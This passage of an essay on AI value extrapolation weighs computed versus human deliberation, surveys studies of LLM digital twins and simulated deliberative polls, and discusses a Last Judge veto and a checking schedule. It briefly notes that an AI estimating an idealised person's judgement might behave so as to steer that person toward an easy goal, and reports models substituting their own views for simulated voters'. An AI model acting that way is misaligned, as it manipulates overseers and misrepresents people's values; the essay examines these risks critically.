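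Suppose somebody reasonably complains that the reflection is unfair to people who hate posting on social media, because they have less influence than people who enjoy it. If the system corrects for this and every other reasonable complaint, it will end up directing the whole process according to its own theory of fair reflection, and the people will only be carrying out its calculation. If it ignores such complaints, the people who most enjoy posting may end up deciding the future.

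This dilemma is serious for a system that has to judge the quality of every influence, but much less so for one that only prevents catastrophes. A system can prevent nuclear war without knowing what people would conclude about population ethics, just as a chess referee can enforce the rules without predicting who will win. People could handle complaints about influence themselves, by arguing about them and changing the rules. They might do it badly, but they already do it in every country with an electoral law. The system would have to step in only when some group was about to make its advantage permanent. Deciding when that is happening takes some judgement about what counts as fair, but much less than predicting all of ethics would.

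The last step of the argument is weaker. Knowing how a process should go may not make its result quick to calculate. Anyone can understand the rules of the squaring puzzle in a minute and still need years to solve it. Similarly, a system might be able to recognise manipulation whenever it occurred but be unable to predict what people would decide without it. The argument also has to assume that reflection has a structure the system could exploit.

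Deliberation can also need a specification, as the computed route does. The more a long reflection relies on an AI to keep it fair, the more of that specification somebody has to write before the reflection can begin. If the designers had to define good reflection in detail to protect it, they would already have done much of the work for a computation, and deliberation could no longer save time by skipping that work.

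### When the simulation is a person

If shortcuts fail and the computation has to follow people's thoughts in detail, the simulated people may be conscious. If they are, fifty years of reflection by 10,000 of them would add up to 500,000 years of conscious experience, and a hundred runs would add up to 50 million. Some of them would live through grief, illness and failed revolutions, since the computation is meant to predict how people respond to such things, and the programmers would presumably switch them all off at the end.

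A rule against conscious simulations makes the predictions less accurate. Yudkowsky noticed that it might also block the extrapolation on particular moral questions, including what makes a simulation sentient. The programmers need to answer that question before they start, but it is one of the questions they would most like to use the extrapolation to answer.

People who accept that the simulations are conscious could run them anyway, with the simulated people's consent and decent conditions. This would take longer, because the programmers could no longer rerun the simulation freely to measure the spread of outcomes, or test rough early versions and then delete them. The two routes would also be harder to compare, because conscious people who spend fifty years arguing about a constitution are deliberating. If the computed route were still faster, it would be because it had become deliberation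 by a population that thinks faster than the rest of humanity.

### Defining the answer without running anything

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid running the extrapolation. He made precise an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named indirect normativity, which means giving an AI its values by describing a process that would find them, instead of listing them.

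The construction uses data about a particular person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of how that person would respond to any input. It places the model in an imaginary environment with a computer of practically unlimited power. There the modelled person can think for as long as they like, study philosophy, simulate whole communities of advisers, or design better minds and let those take over the work. When they are satisfied, they produce an output that determines a score for each outcome. The AI's goal is to bring about the outcomes that score highest.

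No real computer could carry out this deliberation, so the AI estimates its result instead. The result is a definite mathematical fact, just as some extremely remote digit of π is a definite number although nobody will ever calculate it. The AI can be confident early on that the person wouldn't endorse killing everyone, even if it has no view yet on what they would say about the best use of distant galaxies. Its estimates improve as it learns more, and in the meantime it can act on the ones it is sure of.

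So the length of the imaginary deliberation doesn't affect the timetable. Even if it lasted a million years, the AI would begin making estimates on the first day. The specification might also get shorter, because the designers can leave hard philosophical questions to the imaginary person. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers doing this with decision theory, the theory of rational choice. He defines how good a world is as how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection, and says he is not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

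He offered the formalization as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a good estimate of a result that nobody can check. An AI could be badly wrong about the imaginary person and never get evidence of it. Another is that the imaginary person may want to reason about the AI that will use the output, which might give the AI an incentive to behave in ways that lead the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The person could refuse to consider the AI until they understood the danger, but the designers would be relying on them to do so.

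The approach also doesn't solve the problem of irreducibility. If the person's conclusion depends on a million years of detail that nobody can skip, an AI that can't run the deliberation will remain uncertain about the conclusion. It could still take the emergency measures that almost any deliberator would agree on. It might also be able to tell which of two draft constitutions was more likely to be accepted, without being confident enough in either to impose it. Other people would also want to know why the AI was estimating the conclusions of one person, or a few, and not theirs.

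### The break-even point

For a step-by-step simulation, the pieces fit into one formula. Let *Y* be the number of years to simulate, counting all rounds, and *s* the greatest speed-up a simulated mind can reach. *N* is the number of people, *M* the number of repeated runs, *c* the operations per second each mind needs, and *C* the operations per second available. Then

total time = specification + data + *Y* × (the larger of 1/*s* and *NMc*/*C*).

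Either the speed of a single mind or the supply of chips limits how fast the run can go, whichever is tighter. With 8 billion people, the supply of chips is by far the tighter limit. With 10,000 people and one run, the speed of a single mind is the tighter limit, unless a mind can run more than 5,000 times faster than real time.

Suppose the specification takes five years, the data takes one, and simulating 10,000 people for fifty years, a hundred times over, takes another year on all the world's AI chips. The computed route then finishes in seven years, not counting the time people need to check and accept the answer. Living people who needed the full fifty years would finish 43 years later. But if AI advisers helped living people reach the same constitution in three years, they would finish while programmers were still working on the specification, including its definition of wisdom.

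Even an instantaneous run would save only one year of the seven. The computation is faster only if the designers can write and test the specification in less time than people would need to reflect, and if a sample or a coarse model gives the same answer as humanity would. If the simulation has to be detailed enough to be conscious, somebody must also be willing to run it. When the alternative is a short deliberation, the time needed for the specification is the condition most likely to decide which is faster, and AI help with philosophy would speed up both the specification and the deliberation. If the reflection needs centuries, the designers could spend decades on the specification and still finish first.

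## Test how well AI now predicts people's considered views

Nobody has tested whether an AI can predict the result of decades of reflection without simulating it. Researchers have tested how well AI systems predict people's current survey answers, and a few have simulated how several days of organised discussion change those answers.

### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire covering politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and answered it again two weeks later. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language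 model the transcript of that person's interview and told it to imitate them. They left out survey questions that the interviewer had more or less asked already.

These figures cover 150 survey questions and come from the study's revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 for all but one of the simulations.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
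| The sample's commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a perfect score means that the agent matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The agents built from interviews and surveys score 92 percent on this measure, but just giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 percent. The agents therefore close two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

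The agents can still tell people apart, which they can barely do from demographic details alone. Some of this is retrieval, since the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten. The agents did worse at predicting behaviour. In games played for real money, their predictions of people's choices were no better than guessing the average choice every time.

A digital twin is a model of a particular person. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from it were 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164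 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. They scored predictions by closeness, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale counted as 83 percent accurate.

The twins averaged 74.8 percent accuracy. A model given only each person's demographic details averaged 74.6 percent, a model with no personal information 73.4 percent, and random answers 62.9 percent. Giving the twins hundreds of extra answers per person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. It helped a little more with ranking people, raising the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.145 for the demographic model to 0.197 for the twins.

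Peng and colleagues used older models and a different score, so their results are not directly comparable with Park's. Their questions were also further from the data. Park's agents answered a general survey after a general interview, while Peng's twins faced situations that nobody had asked their human counterparts about. An extrapolation would have to go even further beyond the data, to predict people's reactions to arguments they have never heard.

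A model can also have a small average error while failing to predict individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from the people's own writing, and found that many predictions stayed close to the population average. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model can keep its average error small by predicting the middle for everyone, without distinguishing one person from another.

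### Predicting groups

A temporary constitution depends mainly on predictions about groups, which may be easier than predictions about individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. The researchers used the answers that members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers. The earlier answers improved predictions of how later answers were distributed across the panel, especially on stable characteristics and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited.

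*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. A model scores 0 if it does no better than spreading its prediction evenly over the possible answers, and 100 if it matches the real distribution exactly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people disagree. Models had the most trouble predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups.

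Newer models do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 worked from a few example answers, and its predictions on new questions were off by 3.3 percentage points. About one respondent in thirty would have had to answer differently to make the prediction correct. Claude got the direction of differences between groups right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model that used demographic data.

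*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result in South Korea. The researchers had GPT-6-sol play 640 Korean citizens and answer eight policy questions. Its estimates of support within demographic groups were off by 29 points on average, and it got the direction of differences between groups right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. One possible cause is that each simulated citizen gives the most likely answer. If 60 percent of a group favours a policy, the model may have every member favour it. But the average error was just as large when the researchers had the model choose its answers with more randomness, so this can't be the whole explanation.

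Simulated people are also too alike. Two of the Korean personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. In Park's study, agents built from demographic details showed only 70 percent of the spread in real people's answers. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87 percent. The agents' attitudes also matched their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38 even with the interviews, against 0.26 for real people.

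A bigger sample doesn't remove shared errors like these. If a simulated population starts out too uniform, agreement on a constitution will look easier than it is. If its opinions also follow party lines too closely, it will contain too few of the people who might make a compromise possible.

Some group decisions may not be sensitive to such mistakes. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from 2,290 people in Britain who had worked in small groups with an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion and then criticised the mediator's draft of a joint statement. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms instead. Even when models wrote all of a group's criticisms, estimated approval of the final statement hardly changed. However, another AI model, not the participants, estimated that approval,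 and the participants' real opinions had already shaped the draft. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual criticisms, which would have hidden some of the models' mistakes.

### Predicting what deliberation changes

Deliberative polls measure something closer to considered views. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2017, participants in a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the poll with six AI models. For each model, they built 498 agents from real respondents' records and had them read summaries of both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six.

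Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. In the six simulations, support started between 29 and 89 percent and ended between 31 and 49 percent, leaving a majority against in every one. A prediction of no change would have been off by 2.2 points, while the closest simulation was off by 10. Support among one model's agents rose by about the right amount, 1.9 points, but it had started at 28.7 percent.

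The debates made little difference, since agents that never saw each other's arguments ended within 9 points of those that did. An argument's supposed source mattered much more. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent of agents changed sides. The models' knowledge of the real result didn't explain their errors, since giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to that result.

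Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar problems using America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters deliberated together. They gave five models demographic profiles of the participants and the same balanced briefing. On questions about the opposing party, real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50 points. The personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times the real change. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed. Here too, predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the models.

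Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change among the real participants, so personas could shift a lot without reading any relevant argument. The comparison isn't exact, because the real participants also met and talked, while the personas only read.

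In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) looked at how opinions fit together rather than which side won, using 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. If two participants largely agree about the considerations, such as cost or fairness, they should agree about the policies to a similar degree. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their views of the considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations.

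Deliberation raised the index by 0.099 among people but by only 0.029 among agents, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate well. The agents' views started out about a third as diverse as people's and moved slightly apart, while people's views moved closer together. The agents did best on practical matters such as a local bridge, but their index fell on some ethically contested topics, including a city's policy on begging. In a small follow-up, Flechtner based the agents on clusters of real participants' views, which made the agents' views more diverse than people's but did not improve the index.

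The AI discussions scored about as well as human ones for respect and justification, so a convincing transcript is poor evidence of an accurate prediction. But the agents in the main runs did not represent particular participants, so this tests whether AI groups deliberate as people do, and tests forecasting only indirectly. The agents in all three studies also lacked anything like Park's two-hour interviews, and better-informed agents might do better.

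### Weighing long-term interests

CEV requires predicting wishes that people may never have expressed. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a small step toward this. They call a model a delegate if it predicts how a person would vote, and a trustee if it works out which vote would be best for that person. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and compared the two approaches in four models.

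In one version of the trustee approach, the model scores a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combine the scores as

*U* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + *αu*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sup>5</sup>*u*<sub>5</sub>,

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and determines how much the future counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voting for a carbon tax scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while voting against it scores 55 and then 50. If *α* is 0, only the first period counts and the trustee votes no, by 55 to 40. If *α* is 1, it votes yes, by 340 to 305.

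Giving more weight to the long term generally moved votes towards expert opinion on questions where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. But on contested questions, votes moved towards the answer the model gave when it had no voter to represent. With GPT-4o, agreement with that default answer rose from 63 to 83 percent. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59 to 92 percent. Agreement with the models' defaults changed most for Republican profiles, rising from 19 to nearly 62 percent, while for Democratic profiles it fell from 92 to 86 percent.

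Some real Republicans might change their minds in this way if they thought harder about the next thirty years. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the voters were invented. It also can't show that the trustees learned from the experts, since the models' default answers already matched expert opinion on those questions.

Researchers extrapolating people's views could easily mistake this kind of error for success. People who disagree today would appear to converge after reflection, when the model had actually replaced their views with its own. Comparing several models might not reveal the problem, because models from different companies can share the same leanings, as these did. A better check would use models that researchers had trained to have opposite default opinions. If the predicted voter always ended up agreeing with the model, the prediction would be worthless.

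### Three tasks, two of which can be scored

The experiments involve different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

| What the AI predicts | What researchers can compare it with | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| A person's views today | The person's survey answers | Well above simple baselines on familiar topics, much less so on new ones |
| Their views after a weekend of deliberation | A second survey after the event | Worse than predicting no change in the two cases where the comparison is possible |
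| Their views after decades of learning and growth | Nothing | None |

Wali and Tayyab point out that a model can describe a Republican's current opinion accurately and still get wrong how that opinion changes in response to an argument, as GPT-5.1 did. A digital twin may score well on today's views by sticking closely to what the person has already said, but this makes it worse at predicting a change of mind.

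Surveys that follow the same people for decades could partly fill the gap in the last row. Researchers could give an AI someone's answers from 1985 and ask it to predict their answers in 2025. But people's opinions changed over those years with their jobs, their health and the news, and few people became wiser in the way CEV specifies. A model trained on recent text would also already contain a lot of information about how opinions changed.

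### The sealed-prediction test

The most useful missing experiment would have AI systems predict the result of a deliberation that has not happened yet. Wali and Tayyab's procedure of surveying people, briefing them, surveying them again and comparing the changes supplies a good basis. The new test would add rich data about each participant, real discussion and predictions that nobody could adjust afterwards. It might work as follows, with illustrative numbers:

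1. Organisers recruit 2,000 people at random, interview each for two hours, and survey them twice, two weeks apart. The second survey shows how much answers vary without any deliberation.
2. The survey asks about newly written clauses for a temporary constitution, such as who may amend it and by what majority. No model can have seen the results in its training data.
3. Lots decide who deliberates. Half the participants go to four separate assemblies of 250 people, and the other half only answer the surveys, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.
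4. Before the assemblies meet, AI systems receive the interviews, the survey answers and the briefing material. They give a probability for each person's final answers and a predicted share, with a margin of error, for each assembly.
5. An outside body seals the predictions and keeps them from participants and moderators, because knowing the forecast might change the result. It opens them after the final survey.

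The score should depend on how much better the AI does than a forecast of no change. A simple version is

skill = 1 − (the AI's error ÷ the error from predicting no change).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one only as accurate as assuming no change scores 0. The closest Shin-Kori simulation would score about −3.6. Organisers should also separately score predictions about the people who changed their minds, since a twin that repeats everyone's old answers would be right about most of the others.

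Short experiments on people could provide another baseline for AI predictions to beat. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to chatbots for about ten minutes, most of them about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion correlated with those in the polls, but they did not among people who had chatted about travel. Opinions spread out slightly after the policy conversations, whereas they had converged in the polls. Still, if such short experiments predict an assembly's views better than a detailed simulation does, the simulation adds little.

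The test would need many questions, because real shifts in opinion can be as small as those caused by sampling luck. If a fifth of participants switched sides on a question, luck alone would typically shift the net result by about 1.4 points among 1,000 people and 2.8 points in a single assembly of 250. Comparing the four assemblies would also show how much the result depends on who happens to speak. If they ended ten points apart on some clause, an AI that predicted one answer with great confidence would be overconfident, even if its answer matched one of theirs.

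Suppose an AI reached a skill of 0.5 across dozens of questions and in several countries. Designers could then shorten the deliberative route by using it to compare a hundred draft constitutions and taking only the most promising few to real assemblies. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) recommends simulations for this sort of supporting role.

Success would be much weaker evidence about extrapolation over decades. After a weekend, people go home to the same friends, work and beliefs about what counts as a good argument, but all of these can change over fifty years. Organisers could reconvene the assemblies after a month, a year and five years, with new sealed predictions each time. If the errors grew slowly, it would be reasonable to trust predictions somewhat beyond five years, though not as far as fifty.

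If AI failed this test, that wouldn't prove long-range extrapolation impossible, since the chance events that decide the outcome of a weekend's deliberation might average out over decades. But designers of such a system would have only that argument, and no record of correct predictions to support it.

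## Add the time people need to check and accept a computed answer

After a computation produces a draft constitution, people still have to decide whether to trust it. The seven-year illustration for the computed route left out the time this takes, which depends mainly on how far the result is from people's present views.

### One bit from the Last Judge

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if CEV ran exactly as designed and still harmed people. One safeguard is to have someone review the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. The programmers could do this themselves or appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who can only approve or veto the outcome.

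The judge can't ask for changes. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. In his view, programmers who adjust a running extrapolation until they like the result are taking over the world, while programmers who switch it off leave humanity no worse off than before. He sees a real possibility that only 20 percent of people would care about fairness once the computer had extrapolated them, and that the other 80 percent might vote to take away the minority's say. He still refuses to program a ban on such a vote, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong, so the minority's only protection would be the off switch.

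Some failures would never reach the judge, because CEV is supposed to fail visibly if people's volitions are too chaotic or if the system detects that it can't predict their moral judgements. The judge matters most when an extrapolation finishes and looks coherent but is wrong.

A judge with unlimited vetoes could still steer the outcome by rejecting results until they got one they liked, so Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing one result out of three gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing one out of sixteen gives them 4 bits, and he would be extremely reluctant to do that. The later attempts might extrapolate an idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, instead of humanity as it is.

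Each failure would cause a long delay, because Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should then rethink their whole strategy. In the seven-year illustration, they could reuse the data, which took one year to collect, so each further attempt would add six years and three attempts would take 19 years in total.

### The year 1800 judges the year 2000

Yudkowsky doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, while others would be horrified that federal law had forced a few people's opinion about it on every state. Most of the abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks some feature of a good future, perhaps the end of private property, is guaranteed to horrify people today in the same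 way.

A judge's horror is evidence that the computation went wrong, but only weak evidence. Yudkowsky describes a future in which the extrapolated majority believes so strongly in individual rights that it gives infants private universes. The Last Judge sees the weeping parents, reads the learned philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he admits that he wouldn't get ten questions like it right.

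To illustrate what a quick check can do, suppose 80 percent of finished extrapolations are right, and the judge rejects 60 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | 32% | 48% |
| Wrong result | 2% | 18% |

With no check, one result in five is wrong. Among the results the judge approves, about one in seventeen is wrong. But the judge rejects two thirds of all results, and nearly three quarters of those are right. If the attempts are independent, there is a 29 percent chance that the judge rejects three in a row. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a judge who was horrified by the right answer would be horrified again if a better method produced the same answer.

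The judge could take longer to decide. Someone from 1800 who spent twenty years living in modern America might come to approve of interracial marriage, but by then they would have gone through much of the moral change themselves. More time also may not help, because a prejudiced judge could spend an extra year finding better arguments for the prejudice. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't safe overseers of powerful AI, and that lack of time to think isn't their main problem.

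AI systems could do part of the checking. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Before starting the AI irrevocably, he would want to verify that it was significantly better than the programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He leaves open whether a Last Judge would then be necessary. An AI checker might finish in hours, but people would first have to test it on extrapolations with known faults. They can only plant faults they have thought of.

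### What happens when people hear the prediction

Even a correct extrapolation might not settle what people value. In his essay for Forethought, Torges grants that an AI could scan his brain, run an enormous number of simulations and report what a wiser version of him would do. Suppose it reports that with more reflection he would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure, or that as a more whole person he would give up his thirst for revenge. The report wouldn't make him care about the crystal or stop wanting revenge. Torges thinks people change their values by going through the reflection, which he calls becoming, and that hearing the result doesn't have the same effect.

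This argument is weak when the computed answer is close to what a person already values. Fred wants box B as soon as he learns that the diamond is in it, because he wanted the diamond all along. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) starts from the dilemma that new values are either continuous with a person's old ones or not. Continuous values are easy to accept, but they hardly make someone a new person. Values with no connection to the old ones, as with Torges's crystal, would be a real change, but it is hard to see what reason the old self has to adopt them.

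Torges also considers predictions about what he will actually choose, such as "you will accept this constitution". Hearing the prediction may affect his choice, so the prediction has to stay true after he hears it.

| Predictions that stay true once heard | Example | Why it doesn't help the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| One | A voter hears that she will vote yes, and does | She would have voted yes anyway, or the prediction made her do it |
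| None | A defiant voter does the opposite of whatever he hears | The AI can't tell him anything true about his choice |
| Several | Someone grows cynical on hearing that he will, but would have grown generous on hearing that instead | The AI chooses the outcome by choosing what to reveal |

In the last case, the person could tell the AI how to pick, but then he is making the choice himself and has to work out how.

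A forecast of how a whole population will respond can come true even if publishing it changes the response. Suppose 70 percent of people would accept a draft if nobody published a forecast, but some resent being predictable, so publishing a forecast of *p* percent changes support to 90 − *p*/2 percent. A forecast of 70 would be wrong, because support would fall to 55. A forecast of 60 would come true, but publishing it would lower support by ten points. As long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in support, there is always at least one forecast that would come true if published. In a population that likes to join the winning side, there might be several, and whoever chose which one to publish would also be choosing the result.

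The sealed-prediction test avoids these problems by hiding the forecasts. That works for an experiment, but people can't accept a constitution without seeing it. The three cases show why a government can't skip the vote just because a computer has predicted a yes. They don't show that an extrapolation is false, since a claim about what people would want after fifty years of reflection can be true however they react to it today.

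Torges concludes that no prediction of his choices would meaningfully speed up his reflection, which seems too strong. A mathematician who learns from a reliable source that a theorem is true still needs a proof, but she can stop looking for counterexamples. Similarly, an AI that correctly predicted which argument would eventually persuade people could show them that argument first. They would still need time to understand it and look for flaws, but less time than they would have needed to find it themselves.

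### No procedure has authority of its own

People checking an extrapolation also need to know why they should accept it rather than a different one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He finds nothing that singles out one correct way to idealise a person.

In Carlsmith's main example, he meets a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, where light bounces among tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, except to say that it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the same procedure. But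 he might also know that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, and he couldn't tell from this whether the novel contained an insight or had brainwashed him.

Giving people full information may not be neutral, because they may end up with different values if they learn the same things in a different order. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, so programmers could test only a small sample. Even fully informed people would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with their intuitions.

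The programmers could use whichever procedure people favour now, but people may be torn between several or favour one that locks in a false belief early on. Asking which procedure they would favour once idealised is circular. It also rules out very little, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing for showing them the importance of paperclips. Yudkowsky's method of working in rounds avoids the circularity, but its result may depend on its starting point. There's also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years seems good enough, somebody can ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

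Carlsmith leaves room for extrapolations to be useful. Different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, few of his idealised selves would devote themselves to helium or to eating bricks. He might reasonably prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. That is enough for a temporary constitution, because people don't need to know which procedure is correct if several reasonable ones predict that they would accept the same draft. If the predictions differ, people have to deliberate about which procedure to use, and that takes additional time.

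### Trusting an answer without following it

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, and Torges himself expects people to defer to AI systems on factual questions once those systems have repeatedly proved right. So people might accept a computed answer very quickly.

But patients and doctors mostly agree on the aim, and over the years patients learn which doctors are good. Predictions of values after fifty years of reflection have no such record, and Carlsmith thinks there may be no independent truth for them to match. Success in the sealed-prediction test would justify some trust, but only for periods not much longer than those tested. An AI could also earn trust on the factual parts of its answer, such as whether a voting rule would produce deadlock. Neither kind of trust would justify deferring to it about galaxy Joe's mirrors.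 In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends handing most high-stakes decisions entirely to AI systems once they are aligned and well tested, but Torges points out that people must still choose which AI's values to trust.

A more promising way to save time is to have people endorse the procedure before they see its result. Footballers accept a referee before the match, when neither team knows whom the decisions will favour. Endorsing the procedure first also eases the problem of 1800. Some Americans then might have endorsed free debate and a constitution that later generations could amend, although they would have hated much of what these led to. People could study and debate the procedure during the five years in which programmers write the specification, so this might add no time unless testing forces the programmers to change the procedure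 substantially.

But endorsement in advance shouldn't be final. Carlsmith notes that people can reasonably turn against a procedure when they learn it would make them give up something they cherish. If they promised never to reconsider, they would lose one of the best ways to discover that the procedure was faulty. Their endorsement can reasonably commit them to trying a constitution they can repeal, but not an irreversible one.

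It also matters whether people get to see the reasons. Yudkowsky guesses that a working CEV would hurt humanity by arguing with it, or even by displaying its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. But he also says he would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) argues that AI advisors should deliberate and decide together with their users. The advisors should also confront users with conflicts between what users say they value, what they aspire to value and what they do. Lang sees this as protection against an AI hijacking people's values. During a check, this protection seems worth the time it takes. Designers could still have the system withhold its arguments and reasoning after people had accepted the result.

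### A checking schedule

Suppose the computation has produced one of two drafts of a temporary constitution. Most people would readily agree to the short-distance draft if somebody explained it. The long-distance draft requires governments to do something whose purpose nobody today can understand. The durations below are illustrative and leave out formal ratification.

| Stage | Short-distance draft | Long-distance draft |
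|---|---|---|
| Repeat the extrapolation from two other starting procedures | Unnecessary, since people can judge the text | 2 years |
| Look for errors and harmful side effects | 3 months | 1 year |
| Explain the result to randomly chosen assemblies, who may reject it | 2 months | 10 years |
| Last Judge examines the findings and says yes or no | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 6 months | About 13 years |

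The two years for repeating the extrapolation allow a year of computing for each procedure, as in the original run. The ten years are enough if the programmers divide the fifty simulated years into twenty steps, each easy to explain to people who have accepted the previous one, and the assemblies spend six months on each. They would need six months instead of two and a half years because they would already know which arguments to consider. More assemblies would make the verdict more reliable but wouldn't speed it up, since everyone has to take the steps in order. If people needed the full two and a half years for each step, the check would take as long as the reflection the computation was meant to replace.

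Including the seven years for the computation, the short-distance draft would be ready after seven and a half years and the long-distance draft after about 20. A long-distance warning could take effect sooner. If the extrapolation indicates that some irreversible step would be a disaster, for reasons nobody can yet follow, governments could postpone that step while people check the result. This follows Yudkowsky's principle that distance should weaken "stop" much less than "do this".

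The assemblies might also reject a predicted step. Suppose the extrapolation predicts that people will accept a certain argument at step eight, but most members understand it and still reject it. The prediction may be wrong, or the members may be making a mistake they would later regret, and their votes alone can't show which. The organisers need to decide before they begin how to handle such disagreements. If they overrule the members, the assemblies aren't a check on the prediction, but if they accept the members' judgement and the programmers restart the extrapolation from there, each rejection adds another year of computing.

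## Estimate what AI can speed up in human deliberation

The deliberative route would easily be faster if AI advisers could help living people agree on a constitution in three years, but that figure is so far only an assumption. Public deliberation can take much longer over a much smaller question. In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating donor kidneys asked whether it was unfair to the elderly and whether it took enough account of medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, the system got a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

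A deliberation like this involves six main tasks. Somebody has to find the facts, such as how long different patients survive after a transplant, and think of arguments and objections. Doctors and patients may need help to understand what the other side means by "fair". Somebody then drafts a text that most people might accept and tallies opinions of it. Finally, people decide. The speed-up factor for a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so if AI cuts ten days of work to two, the factor is 5.

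### A century of research in a decade

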